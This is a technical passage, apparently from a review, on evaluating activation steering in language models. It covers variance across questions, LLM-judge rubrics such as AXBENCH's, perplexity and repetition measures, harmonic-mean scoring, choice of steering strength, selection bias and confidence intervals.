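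Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found similar results on 36 datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each dataset, they built vectors from 250 examples and tested them on 500 questions. They tried seven kinds of training prompt, with and without instructions, worked examples and a supplied answer. Vectors from all seven raised the logit difference on average, but lowered it on about a third of all test questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

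The average effect doesn't show how much a vector's effect varies between questions. Suppose two vectors are tested on ten questions. Vector A raises m by 1 on every question, while vector B raises it by 3 on six questions and lowers it by 2 on four. Both have an average effect of +1.

| | Vector A | Vector B |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in m | +1 | +1 |
| Questions pushed the wrong way | 0 | 4 |
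| Matching answers if every m starts at −0.5 | 10 | 6 |
| Matching answers if every m starts at −2 | 0 | 6 |

Vector A is clearly better if the model is close to choosing the desired answer, and useless if it is far away. The average change doesn't show which is the case. Neither does the share of questions that moved the wrong way, since a fall of 0.01 counts the same as a fall of 2. An evaluator needs the distribution of changes and the starting points. A judge's ratings have the same problem. An average concept score of 1 may come from ten answers that each mention the concept faintly, or from five answers full of the concept and five without it.

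Part of the variation comes from the multiple-choice format. Tan and colleagues randomised whether A or B was the matching answer, but models were still easier to steer towards one letter than the other. The favoured letter was B in a dataset on corrigibility and A in one on self-awareness. They also saw a general trend towards "Yes" over "No". With the letters balanced, a vector that only favoured A would push half of the questions the right way and half the wrong way, so its effects would form two clusters. Tan and colleagues saw two clusters in some of their least steerable datasets. Answer letters and yes/no wording explained a large share of the variation in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

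Braun and colleagues also found that steering had larger effects, and shifted answers the wrong way on fewer questions, when the differences between hidden states for individual pairs of answers in the training examples pointed in similar directions. When these differences were scattered, their average was a direction that few of the examples shared. Steering also worked better when the hidden states for matching and non-matching answers formed well-separated groups along the steering vector. An evaluator can check both properties before steering.

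Both studies used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old, so their percentages don't apply to free text or to current models. But Gao and colleagues also found this variation across open-ended prompts, with the concept appearing on some and not on others.

### Concepts that are hard to score

For some concepts, successful steering produces text that looks broken. If a feature represents commas, a strong injection fills the answer with them, as it should, but the judge gives the text 0 for fluency, which makes the overall score 0. A weaker injection leaves the text readable, but commas are so common in ordinary text that a judge could give the unsteered answer the same concept score. A feature for the word "of" has the same problem. In these cases, counting occurrences works better than using a judge. If commas rise from 5 to 12 per hundred words on the same prompts, the injection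 has had an effect, regardless of how the text reads.

AXBENCH has milder versions of this problem because its concepts come from SAE feature labels. One of them is "C/C++ programming syntax elements such as data types, function definitions, and variable declarations". The steering tests draw on a shared pool of instructions for all concepts, so the model may be asked to include code syntax in an answer where it doesn't belong. Under the rubric, the model must then either leave the concept out or include it awkwardly.

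Labels that describe a single token are also difficult to score. For example, "Statements or phrases involving the act of saying or expressing something" may describe a feature that is active mainly on "said". If so, a story in which every line ends with "he said" would succeed in that the word appears, but a judge might expect a passage about speech. The scale from 0 to 2 also fits poorly, because a single word is either present or absent. An evaluator can decide in advance to count the word, provided that the label describes the feature correctly, which is a separate question.

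Ambiguous words cause the opposite error, in which the word appears but the concept doesn't. Another AXBENCH concept is "Terms related to root in mathematical contexts". If the steered text is about the roots of an oak tree, counting the word "root" would wrongly score it as a success. For their tests of concept detection, Wu and colleagues had a language model list words related to a concept, pick those with more than one meaning, and write texts that used them in an unrelated sense, which a good detector has to reject. Their steering tests have no such check and rely on the judge to tell the meanings apart.

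Some concepts appear in a model's text even without steering, so the final score alone can overstate what steering added. "Statements about the nature and condition of entities", also on the AXBENCH list, describes a good part of all written English. The results of Xenos and colleagues on personality traits show how much this can matter. Without steering, Qwen3-8B already scored 67.7 out of 100 for expressing five traits such as openness and agreeableness, but only 19.7 for basic emotions. Their projected vector raised the personality score by 18.6 points, to 86.3, and the emotion score by 60.4 points, to 80.1. Personality had the higher final score, but its gain was smaller even as a share of the possible improvement (58% against 75%). A method that rotates the hidden states scored 70.2 on personality, only 2.5 points more than the model scored without steering.

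When steering is meant to remove a concept, the test checks that the concept is absent, and it needs prompts on which the unsteered model would express the concept. Macocco and colleagues tested removing toxicity on prompts written to provoke toxic text, and used a classifier to measure the share of harmless continuations. They also reversed their judge's usual scale, so that 2 meant no toxic content at all. But text can lack a concept for many reasons. For example, an answer that repeats "carrot" a hundred times is also harmless.

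On the quarter of continuations that mattered most, the myopia vector that Pres and colleagues tested made farsighted text less likely by 0.05, but it also made myopic text less likely by 0.02. Tracking only the unwanted farsighted text would have suggested successful suppression and missed the drop in myopic text, so a removal test has to measure the acceptable text as well.

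## Measuring fluency and relevance to the instruction

Text that is full of the target concept can still be unreadable or fail to address the prompt. Most evaluations measure these failures with one score for fluency and one for relevance, but at least five properties are involved: grammar, coherence (whether the sentences make sense together), repetition, relevance to the prompt, and truth.

Wu and colleagues print an answer that has only some of these properties. It comes from the same natural-selection test, but with an SAE feature for enjoyable experiences as the injected vector. The answer opened with "Natural selection was a resounding success!" and then reviewed "the event", praising the participants' enthusiasm and the attendees' engagement. It is grammatical and doesn't loop, and its sentences fit together, but it treats natural selection as something like a conference, so much of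 it is false or meaningless. Headings such as "Variation" and "Adaptability" keep it loosely on the topic, but a student would learn almost nothing from it. The judge gave it 2 for fluency, 1 for relevance and 1 for the concept. None of these scores measures truth, which requires separate tests of knowledge and reasoning.

### Perplexity

The usual automatic measure of fluency in steering studies is perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts a text:

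PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁))

Here T is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the scoring model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. Lower perplexity is meant to indicate more fluent text, but *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) calls it only a weak proxy for fluency and notes that a fluent sentence can still have the wrong meaning.

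Repetition breaks the link between perplexity and fluency. Suppose a steered model writes the same four-token phrase five times. On the first pass, each token has a probability of 0.05. The scoring model then picks up the pattern and gives each of the other 16 tokens a probability of 0.9:

PPL = exp((4 × 3.00 + 16 × 0.105) / 20) ≈ 2.0

An ordinary 20-token sentence in which half the tokens have a probability of 0.5 and half 0.05 has a perplexity of about 6.3. This is three times the loop's perplexity, so the loop looks more fluent. Further repeats would lower the loop's perplexity towards 1.1.

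In *Perturbation, Not Provenance* (2026), a study of steering as a way to watermark text, a Qwen model steered towards formality wrote "singular and singularly singular" over and over. The output's perplexity was only 1.15 times that of unsteered text. The study's rule for discarding destroyed text applied only above ten times the unsteered perplexity, so it did not catch this output.

Perplexity measures fluency better when steering garbles text than when it makes text repetitive. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) tested steering on four diffusion language models, which refine all the positions in a text together over many steps. For three of them, perplexity correlated strongly with an LLM judge's fluency ratings (0.77 to 0.88 in absolute value). For the fourth, LLaDA, strong steering produced repetitive text and the correlation was +0.21. It should be clearly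 negative if perplexity is a useful measure, because lower perplexity is meant to indicate more fluent text. Steering LLaDA towards several attributes at once, with constant strength, improved the average perplexity from 7.1 to 5.3, but the judge's fluency rating fell from 3.56 to 2.20 out of 5.

The choice of scoring model also affects perplexity. If the steered model scores its own text with the vector still in place, it uses the same probabilities that produced the text. A vector that makes "joy" 99% likely at every step would produce text that is almost entirely "joy", with a near-perfect perplexity of about 1.01. Removing the vector before scoring helps, but the model still assigns high probability to its own habitual phrasing. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) used this approach with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and reported mean perplexities of 2.27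 without steering and 2.48 with it. The paper describes such self-scored values as relative, not absolute. An evaluator who wants to compare several models needs one outside model to score them all, and Macocco and colleagues used OLMo2-13B. An outside model removes the self-scoring bias but not the problem of repetition. In the watermark study, a second scoring model gave a similar result to the first for the "singular" text.

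Some studies instead report the steered model's perplexity on a fixed text that people wrote, which measures damage to the model's predictions. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), steering against fabrication with one vector gave a perplexity of 7.99 on Wikipedia text at a strength of −0.5, and 276 at −1.5. Random vectors left perplexity near the baseline. A large rise like this is a warning sign, but it doesn't measure the fluency of the model's own answers, which needs a separate test.

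### Repetition and variety

The type-token ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. The looped phrase in the numerical example has a ratio of 4/20, or 0.2, if each token is a separate word. An ordinary 20-word sentence that uses "the" three times and repeats no other word has a ratio of 0.9.

Another approach is to combine variety with perplexity. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) does this with a Fluency-Diversity Rate:

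FDR = D² / ln(PPL)

where D is the share of adjacent word pairs in the text that are distinct. The table applies these measures to the five carrot texts from the previous section. The perplexities come from Macocco and colleagues, and the other values follow from counting words and word pairs.

| Text | Perplexity | Type-token ratio | FDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence on London's financial district | 14.41 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
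| Story opening about a young rabbit | 17.47 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Two sentences on the carrot and vitamin A | 5.15 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| "Carrots are carrot", over and over | 4.29 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 | 0.86 | 0.26 |

Perplexity ranks the loop as the best text and the well-formed question as the worst. The question is short, so the scoring model has little context, and "carrot" is a surprising word after "the sound of the". The type-token ratio ranks the loop last by a wide margin. However, the ratio tends to fall as a text gets longer, because words like "the" and "of" recur, so it is only fair for comparing texts of similar length. It also ignores word order, so shuffling the sentence about the rabbit would make it nonsense but leave its ratio at 0.90. The FDR would reflect the shuffled version's higher perplexity, but it still penalizes the question for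 being unusual.

Both ratios are computed on a single text, so a model that gave every prompt the same well-written paragraph about carrots would still pass. Generation similarity detects this repetition by averaging the cosine similarity between the embeddings of all pairs of answers that a model produces for one concept. It is 0.21 for the five texts in the table and 0.49 for the three that mention carrots, so it rises when steering works as well as when the answers become monotonous. A fair baseline would be the similarity between answers from an unsteered model prompted to write about carrots.

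Sampling settings can hide repetition from all of these measures. Many steering studies apply a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. Wu and colleagues left it out because ordinary users rarely set one, and they observed that perplexity rose more sharply with such penalties. A penalty may therefore replace repetition with garbled text without improving the steering.

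### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning compared

In June 2026, Macocco and colleagues used most of these measures and an LLM judge to compare five ways of getting a model to write about a concept. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters and SmolLM3 with 3 billion. For each, they used a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. The 60 concepts were ten categories, such as vegetables and sports, plus five members of each.

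Another model wrote 400 sentences about each concept. The three steering methods compared these with sentences about the other concepts:

- ITI trains a linear probe on the two sets and pushes the outputs of the attention layers along its direction.
- Contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds its averaged difference to the attention outputs at each new token.
- Linear AcT applies its fitted linear map at the normalisation layers.

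They fine-tuned with LoRA on the 400 sentences. For prompting, they put a line such as "You are an expert of X" before the request. For each combination of model, method and concept, they then generated 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens from generic prompts such as "Tell a story".

On the base models, fluency and relevance dropped sharply when steering produced a high concept score, at least partly because of repetition. SmolLM3, steered towards carrots with Linear AcT, wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" again and again. CAA had the best balance of the three steering methods. Prompting and fine-tuning brought out the concept more clearly than any of them and kept the text more fluent. For example, when asked to tell a myth, a fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B began with a lone carrot thriving through a long, dark night.

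Steering hardly worked on the instruction-tuned models. Concept scores were barely above those of unsteered models, and most of the text was indistinguishable from unsteered text. Fluency was close to the maximum of 2, but only because the injection had changed so little. Macocco and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes models resistant to steering, but that may be too general. They describe a search over settings only for fine-tuning, and recommend searching over settings for ITI and Linear AcT in future work. Xenos and colleagues tuned the strength of their vectors and did steer Qwen3-8B successfully, so a stronger injection or a better vector might have made a difference here too.

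The ranking reversed when the task was to remove a concept. On the toxicity prompts, prompting and fine-tuning removed less toxicity than any of the three steering methods, often by a significant margin. However, toxicity was the only concept tested, and the simple prompts may not be the best available. The judge's safety training also often stopped it from rating relevance on these prompts, so harmless but irrelevant text could score very well.

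The study also compared cheap measures with the judge's scores:

| Cheap measure | Judge's score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the concept's name | Concept | 0.97 |
| Share that a classifier calls harmless | Absence of toxicity | 0.96 |
| Similarity to the instruction | Relevance | 0.83 |
| Type-token ratio | Fluency | 0.81 |
| Perplexity | Fluency | 0 |

These correlations use averages for each combination of model and method, not scores for individual texts. Perplexity was a poor measure of fluency because it was low for repetitive loops and high for fluent but unusual text from fine-tuned models, such as a description of fabric "like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer". The type-token ratio did well because steering damaged the text mainly by making it repetitive. Macocco and colleagues doubt that it would detect subtler damage from better methods.

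Instruction similarity, the cosine between the embeddings of the prompt and the answer, can be higher for an answer that restates the prompt than for one that does what it asks. A dictionary-style definition of sound scored 0.66 for "Describe a sound", while a passage about travellers packing up as the sun set over a lake scored 0.33 for "Narrate a journey". Repeating the prompt's words also raised the score of an unsteered model's answer to "Tell a secret", which was "I don't have secrets to share". The judge's relevance scoring was lenient too, with 72% of the texts getting the top mark.

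### What the judges see

LLM judges can, in principle, recognise both a loop and an unusual but well-formed sentence. The AXBENCH fluency judge receives only the steered text. It is instructed to look for unnatural phrasing, awkward transitions, grammatical errors and repetitive structures, and to disregard completeness, relevance, informativeness and "coherence with any broader context". It scores incomprehensible or repetitive text 0, text with noticeable errors 1, and nearly perfect text 2. The answer about natural selection as a successful event meets the criteria for the 2 it received.

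The AXBENCH instruction judge receives the instruction and the text, but not the concept. It rates only how closely the text is related to the instruction "in terms of topic", regardless of grammar, coherence or informativeness. Unrelated text gets 0, minimally or indirectly related text gets 1, and clearly related text gets 2. An answer full of false statements about natural selection could therefore score 2, and so could a refusal that names the topic. Wu and colleagues added the fluency score because a model could otherwise get high scores from the other two judges with fragments related to the concept and the instruction.

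Later studies have tightened the instruction rubric. Macocco and colleagues told their judge to give a score of 1 to a text that merely comments on the instruction or specifies it further. Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, rewrote all three rubrics and used them to check that their steering vectors worked. Their instruction score measures whether the response attempts the task, and it still doesn't depend on the quality of the answer. A refusal that doesn't engage with the prompt gets 0, and a response that drifts off-topic gets 1.

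| Judge | Sees in AXBENCH | Sees in Cowley and colleagues' version |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Text | Prompt and text |
| Instruction | Instruction and text | Prompt and text |
| Concept | Concept and text | Concept, prompt and text |

Showing the prompt to the fluency judge may help it recognize when repetition is appropriate, such as a chorus in a requested song. But the judge may also give a fluent but irrelevant answer a lower fluency score, despite the rubric's instruction to ignore relevance. The answer would then lose points for irrelevance in both the fluency and relevance scores.

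### Answers cut off at the token limit

Evaluations limit the length of answers to save computation (to 128 tokens in AXBENCH), so many answers stop in the middle of a sentence. If a judge treats the cut-off ending as an error, it lowers the score because of the length limit rather than the steering.

AXBENCH accounts for incomplete text by calling it a "sentence fragment" and telling the fluency judge to ignore whether it is complete. This seems to work at least sometimes, since three of the printed answers about natural selection stop mid-sentence and still score 2 for fluency.

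Cowley and colleagues are more explicit. They state in their rubric that responses have a fixed token budget, that the end-of-response marker has been removed, and that stopping mid-sentence "is NOT a fluency defect". But they also give 0 to a response that ends mid-word, which they treat as "a real generation failure". This is a mistake, or at least a risk, because tokens can be pieces of words. A good answer whose 128th token is the first half of "photosynthesis" would get 0 for fluency and therefore 0 overall. Trimming each answer to its last complete sentence before judging would avoid the problem.

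Removing the end marker also prevents the judge from telling whether the model finished or ran out of tokens. A steered model that never stops by itself has a defect, and an evaluator can count such cases without a judge.

A better fluency rubric doesn't help with relevance, which also depends on where the answer stops. The meadow answer had just begun to connect its scenery to evolution when it reached the limit. It might have gone on to explain natural selection or returned to the birdsong. Macocco and colleagues checked continuations of 300 tokens and found negligible relative changes in their measures. But their prompts were as simple as "Describe a place", and a question that needs a long explanation could give a different result.

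### When the concept counts against relevance

An answer can lose points for relevance because the steering worked. The usual test injects a concept unrelated to the question, and the AXBENCH instruction judge, which isn't told the concept, can't distinguish the intended addition from a lapse. Cowley and colleagues tell their instruction judge to ignore the concept, but this doesn't fully resolve the problem. A response scores 2 for the concept only if the concept is "a central or recurring feature of the response". If golf is central to an answer about tax, the judge has to decide whether the golf is the concept, which it should ignore, or drift, for which the answer should lose a point. Losing that point lowers an otherwise perfect overall score from 2 to 1.5.

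There is a good case for some deduction for irrelevance, because without one a page about picnics could get full marks as an answer to a question about natural selection. But the deduction doesn't affect all concepts equally. A cheerful tone can run through a complete explanation without taking up space, while carrots need sentences of their own, which displace part of the answer when the limit is 100 or 128 tokens. Macocco and colleagues found that relevance tended to fall as the text's similarity to the concept rose, and nearly all their concepts were things or subjects. The same method could therefore score lower on a list of vegetables than on a list of moods.

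The relevance score should depend on whether the concept replaces the answer or accompanies it. A response that explains natural selection properly and also mentions a picnic has done what the prompt asked and should keep its 2 for relevance. If the picnic replaces the explanation, the response should lose points. Evaluators could make this explicit in the rubric by scoring whether the response contains what the prompt requested, regardless of what else it contains.

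Judges sometimes make this distinction already. In AXBENCH's prompting baseline, the model is told to include the concept even if it "seems out of context". When asked about natural selection, the prompted model explained how birds with better-suited beaks leave more offspring, and compared nature to a master artist. The response received 2 for relevance and 2 for fluency, but 1 for the concept. The same deduction applies to prompted and steered models on the same concepts, so it distorts comparisons between them less than it distorts their scores.

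## Combining the scores and choosing the steering strength

An evaluator tests each steering method at many strengths and rates every answer for concept, relevance and fluency. To rank two methods, the evaluator also has to decide how to combine the three ratings and which strength should represent each method, and either decision can change the ranking.

### The AXBENCH protocol

Several later evaluations adapt the procedure that Wu and colleagues released in January 2025. It has six steps:

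1. **Concepts.** They collected SAE feature labels from Neuronpedia and sampled 500 for each of the four layers they tested.
2. **Training examples.** They obtained the 72 responses with each concept and the 72 ordinary ones by using instructions from public sets of general questions, Python puzzles and school maths problems.
3. **Test instructions.** They drew 10 instructions per concept from AlpacaEval, a separate collection for testing chat models.
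4. **Steered answers.** The model answered each instruction at 14 strengths, in up to 128 tokens.
5. **Judging.** GPT-4o mini rated each answer in three separate calls, for concept, relevance and fluency.
6. **Selection.** For each concept, they found the strength with the best overall score on five of the instructions, and reported the score at that strength on the other five.

Evaluating one method at one layer takes 70,000 answers and 210,000 judge calls. The final average includes only 2,500 of those answers, five per concept.

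The calls are separate because the judge tended to overlook a missing concept when given everything at once. Wu and colleagues report that having the judge write an explanation before each rating worked significantly better than asking for the rating directly, though they give no figures. A language model writes its tokens in order, so the explanation can influence the rating only if it comes first. They also found the three-point scale crucial for stable ratings.

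Prompting and fine-tuning have no steering strength to choose, so these baselines were scored on one answer per test instruction. This kept the number of scored answers the same across methods.

### The overall score

The overall score of an answer is the harmonic mean of its concept score C, instruction score I and fluency score F:

O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),  with O = 0 if any of the three is 0

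An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. An answer with 2, 2 and 0 gets 0, although its ordinary average is 1.33. The table applies the formula to three of the answers about natural selection from earlier sections.

| Answer | C | I | F | Ordinary average | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds' beaks, from a prompted model | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| Meadow at sunset | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.2 |
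| Playground, without the concept | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

With an ordinary average, the playground answer would get half marks even though the steering had no visible effect. An unsteered model could score even higher, since a fluent and relevant answer without the concept would average 1.33.

An answer's overall score can only be 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Because no score lies between 0 and 1, a low average means most answers scored 0. In AXBENCH, the difference in means had an average overall score of 0.239, so only about 12% to 24% of its answers scored above 0. The share would be 12% if those answers all scored 2, and 24% if they all scored 1. At least three quarters of the answers therefore got a 0 on at least one of the three ratings.

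The formula is also much more sensitive to changes at the bottom of the scale than at the top. If relevance and fluency are both 2, raising the concept score from 0 to 1 raises the overall score from 0 to 1.5. Raising it from 1 to 2 adds only another 0.5. The average overall score therefore depends mostly on how often the judge gives a 0, and much less on whether it gives a 1 or a 2.

An injection scores 0 if it is too weak to bring out the concept or so strong that the model repeats itself. An evaluator who sees only an average of 0.1 therefore can't tell whether to raise or lower the strength.

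The order of averaging matters too. Suppose that one answer scores 2 for concept, 2 for relevance and 0 for fluency, and another scores 0, 2 and 2. Each has an overall score of 0, so their average is 0. If the evaluator averages the three ratings first, they become 1, 2 and 1, and the formula gives

3 / (1 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.2

The second calculation gives a respectable score to a method that produced one broken answer and one without the concept. Averaging the ratings first never gives a lower result than scoring each answer separately, because the harmonic mean is a concave function. Yang and colleagues say they compute the score for each answer and then average over prompts and concepts. If a paper reports only the three average ratings, putting them into the formula gives an upper limit on the average overall score.

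### Ways to choose the strength

Wu and colleagues choose the best strength for each concept separately. This suits steering vectors because the same strength can be too weak for one concept and destructive for another. But they also assume that the user can tune every concept before using it. Someone who picks a feature from a list of thousands and injects it at a default strength may get much worse results.

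For each method, Yang and colleagues choose the single strength with the highest average overall score across all concepts. This is closer to how a default setting would perform, but it favors methods whose vectors all work at about the same strength over methods whose equally good vectors need different strengths. They chose the strengths using the full set of evaluation prompts, which they acknowledge may make the results somewhat optimistic. They kept the same strengths for their tests in other languages and with less training data.

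The simplest approach is to report the highest score a vector reaches at any strength on the test prompts. Cowley and colleagues did this to check that their vectors worked, not to rank steering methods. Their range of strengths included 0, so this highest score could not be lower than the unsteered model's score on the same prompts.

Another approach is to require a minimum quality. For emotions and personality traits, Xenos and colleagues report the highest concept score at which fluency and relevance both exceed 85%. The text is then readable by construction, and the reported figure is easy to interpret. But small differences near the threshold can have large effects. Suppose a method has these averages out of 100:

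| Strength | Concept | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 62 | 93 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 74 | 88 | 91 |
| 0.6 | 89 | 84 | 90 |

Lowering the threshold from 85 to 80 raises the method's score from 74 to 89. Quality above the threshold also doesn't count, so a method with relevance of 86 and one with relevance of 99 can tie. Xenos and colleagues report that their method kept its lead at the other thresholds they tried.

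The rule for choosing a strength can also leave out one of the ratings. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, trained a language model with a separate input channel for concepts and tested whether adversarial prompts could undo the steering. They attacked each method at the strength with the highest harmonic mean of the concept and fluency ratings, leaving out relevance. Under this rule, a fluent page about picnics in reply to a question about natural selection could get the maximum score of 2, although its overall score would be 0. The rule therefore tends to favour stronger injections than the overall score would.

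### Why the highest of several noisy scores is too high

Choosing a strength and scoring it on the same answers inflates the result, because the highest score is partly luck. Suppose that all 14 strengths work equally well for some concept, and that each answer has a 20% chance of scoring 1.5 and otherwise scores 0. The true average is then 0.30 at every strength. With five answers per strength, and if the strengths vary independently, the highest of the 14 averages has an expected value of 0.79.

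| How the evaluator chooses and scores the strength | Expected score (true value 0.30) |
|---|---|
| Best of 14 per concept, scored on the same 5 answers | 0.79 |
| Best of 14 per concept, scored on the same 10 answers | 0.65 |
| Best of 2 per concept, scored on the same 5 answers | 0.44 |
| Best of 14 for the whole method, scored on the same 5,000 answers | 0.31 |
| Best of 14 per concept on 5 answers, scored on 5 others | 0.30 |

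Testing on held-out instructions prevents inflated scores because luck on the first five answers doesn't carry over to the others. The chosen strength may have done well by chance, but its expected score on new instructions is still 0.30. Using one strength for the whole method also reduces the inflation, because luck has little effect on an average over ten answers for each of 500 concepts. The upward bias that Yang and colleagues acknowledge is therefore probably small.

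In real evaluations the inflation is smaller than in the first rows of the table, because some strengths are clearly worse than others and an easy instruction raises the score at several strengths at once. But the table shows how choosing the best strength can make a comparison unfair. Prompting has a single setting, so its expected score would be 0.30 in this example, while an equally good steering method would get 0.79 from the strength that happens to score highest. A method tested at 14 strengths would also beat an identical one tested at two.

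Cowley and colleagues extended their tests from Gemma-2-2B to two models with 32 billion parameters. To save computation, they tried only nine of their 15 strengths and six of their 12 prompts on the larger models. Testing fewer strengths lowers the expected maximum score, and using fewer prompts raises it, so they recalculated Gemma's scores on the same strengths and prompts before comparing the models.

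Cross-validation holds out data while making fuller use of the prompts. Xenos and colleagues split the evaluation prompts into three parts, tuned the settings for each concept in three rounds, and chose the final values by majority vote. In ordinary three-fold cross-validation, each prompt helps to choose the settings in two of the three rounds, and the score on a round's remaining prompts is held out. Scoring the final settings on all the prompts is not a held-out test, because every prompt has influenced the vote.

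Besides the strength, their projected vector had two settings to tune that a plain difference in means does not have, the number of eigenvectors and the weight r. To check how much this mattered, they fixed both extra settings for all concepts. On AXBENCH concepts in Gemma-2-9B, the overall score fell from 0.84 to 0.70, while the best competing steering method scored 0.53. Tuning the extra settings therefore accounted for less than half of the lead.

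Even with held-out scoring, an evaluator with only five answers per strength will often choose the worse strength. Suppose each answer scores either 1.5 or 0, and the chance of scoring 1.5 is 40% at one strength and 20% at another, so the true averages are 0.60 and 0.30. With five answers each and ties broken at random, the evaluator picks the worse strength about a quarter of the time, which lowers the expected held-out score from 0.60 to about 0.53. That score correctly describes the method as tuned on five answers per strength, but it underestimates what the method could do with better tuning.

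### A single score or a curve

An evaluator can avoid choosing a single strength by plotting a curve of the concept score against a measure of quality or damage, with one point for each strength. If one method has a higher concept score at every level of quality or damage, it is better for any user who cares only about the two measures plotted. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on how much damage the user will accept.

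Wu and colleagues already plotted concept scores against instruction scores in 2025, alongside their single overall score. Papers from 2026 have given the curves a larger role and changed what goes on the second axis. Castillo and colleagues plot the concept score against quality, which they define as the harmonic mean of fluency and relevance:

Q = 2 / (1/F + 1/I)

They tested 100 concepts with 10 instructions each, at 12 strengths. On Pythia-2.8B, an older open model that they had fine-tuned for chat, the difference in means came close to their own model's concept scores only at strengths where quality had collapsed. If they had reported only the highest concept scores, the two would have looked similar. Overall scores would have shown the difference in means doing badly, but not that it could bring out the concept at the expense of quality.

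Yang and colleagues go further and measure cost on eleven tests. Besides fluency and relevance, these cover language understanding, knowledge, mathematics, following exact instructions, resistance to harmful requests, needless refusals, truthfulness and two forms of social bias. The cost at strength α is the average loss compared with the unsteered model:

cost(α) = (1/11) Σₖ (Mₖ(0) − Mₖ(α)) / Rₖ

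Here Mₖ is the score on test k, with higher values always better, and Rₖ is that test's range. They still use the overall score to choose strengths for some experiments, but not to judge the balance between steering and side effects. The two measures can rank methods differently. A-PSR, a steering method that learns how strongly to intervene at each token, beat prompting on the overall score but had larger side effects on the eleven tests.

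The average drop in ability can hide as much detail as the overall score does. A drop of 0.09 may mean that every ability fell by 9% of its range, or that one disappeared completely while the other ten stayed the same. An improvement on one test also offsets a loss on another, and Yang and colleagues found weak injections that improved some scores. The average weights all tests equally, but a user who wants a maths tutor would weight them differently from one who wants safe refusals. Yang and colleagues therefore tried other weights and also show the abilities separately.

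Curves that average over concepts have another weakness. Suppose steering works perfectly for concept A at a strength of 1 and for concept B at a strength of 4, and the evaluator rates concept and quality each from 0 to 2.

| Strength | Concept A (concept, quality) | Concept B (concept, quality) | Average (concept, quality) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 2 | 1, 2 |
| 4 | 2, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
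| Best for each concept | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

The curve passes through the first two averages but does not reach the third. This makes it look as if the method must trade the concept against quality, even though neither vector requires that tradeoff. AXBENCH scales the strength to each concept's normal activation, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

An average point also doesn't show whether the answers were all mediocre or an even mix of unsteered and broken ones. The share of answers that express the concept and remain readable and relevant would distinguish the two cases. A curve only avoids inflated scores if readers compare it as a whole. Picking its best point afterwards and quoting that as the method's score inflates the score again, because that strength may have done best partly by luck.

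### Uncertainty from prompts, samples and concepts

AXBENCH's averages across concepts are much more reliable than its scores for individual concepts. In the example with a 20% chance of scoring 1.5, the standard deviation of an answer's score is 0.6. The standard error of an average over five answers is 0.6/√5, or about 0.27, nearly as large as the true average of 0.30. A list of a method's best and worst concepts would therefore partly reflect chance.

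Some of this noise comes from the choice of instructions and some from random sampling, since the steered model would write a different answer if run again. Wu and colleagues also ran the judge at a temperature of 1, so it can give the same answer different ratings. Greedy decoding would make the answers repeatable, but the scores would still depend on which five instructions were chosen.

The average over all concepts has two sources of error:

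variance = σ²_concept / n + σ²_answer / (n·m)

where n is the number of concepts, m is the number of answers per concept, σ_concept is the standard deviation of the true averages between concepts, and σ_answer is that of the answers within a concept. Suppose these are 0.3 and 0.6. With 500 concepts and five answers each, the standard error is 0.018, and a 95% interval extends about 0.035 either side of the average. Doubling the answers per concept would reduce the standard error to 0.016. Doubling the number of concepts instead would reduce it to 0.013 with the same number of answers.

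An evaluator can estimate the interval from the data by resampling concepts. The evaluator draws 500 concepts at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, includes all of each concept's answers, and computes the average. The evaluator repeats this several thousand times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. Each concept's answers stay together because they all depend on the same vector. Resampling the 2,500 answers as if they were unrelated would give a standard error of 0.013 in this example, instead of the correct 0.018.

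To compare two methods, an evaluator must resample the difference between their scores on each concept. Some concepts are hard for every method, and subtracting the scores removes that shared difficulty. Suppose one method averages 0.34 and the other 0.30, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.4. The 95% interval for the gap of 0.04 then runs from about 0.005 to 0.075, which excludes zero. If the evaluator treated the two sets of scores as independent, the interval would run from −0.01 to 0.09.

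AXBENCH reports average steering scores without confidence intervals. A companion table gives win rates, which compare each method with SAE features on each concept and count a tie as half a win. The difference in means had an average win rate of 58.7%, although its average overall score was 45% higher than the SAE features' score. Win rates don't measure the size of a win, and concepts on which both methods score 0 pull the rate towards 50%.

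Results from small sets of concepts call for particular caution. Full fine-tuning took so much compute that Wu and colleagues tested it on only 20 concepts. If its scores varied between concepts with a standard deviation of 0.4, the 95% confidence interval would extend almost 0.2 on either side of the average. Yang and colleagues also used 20 concepts for full fine-tuning, and 50 for the more compute-intensive of their ability tests.

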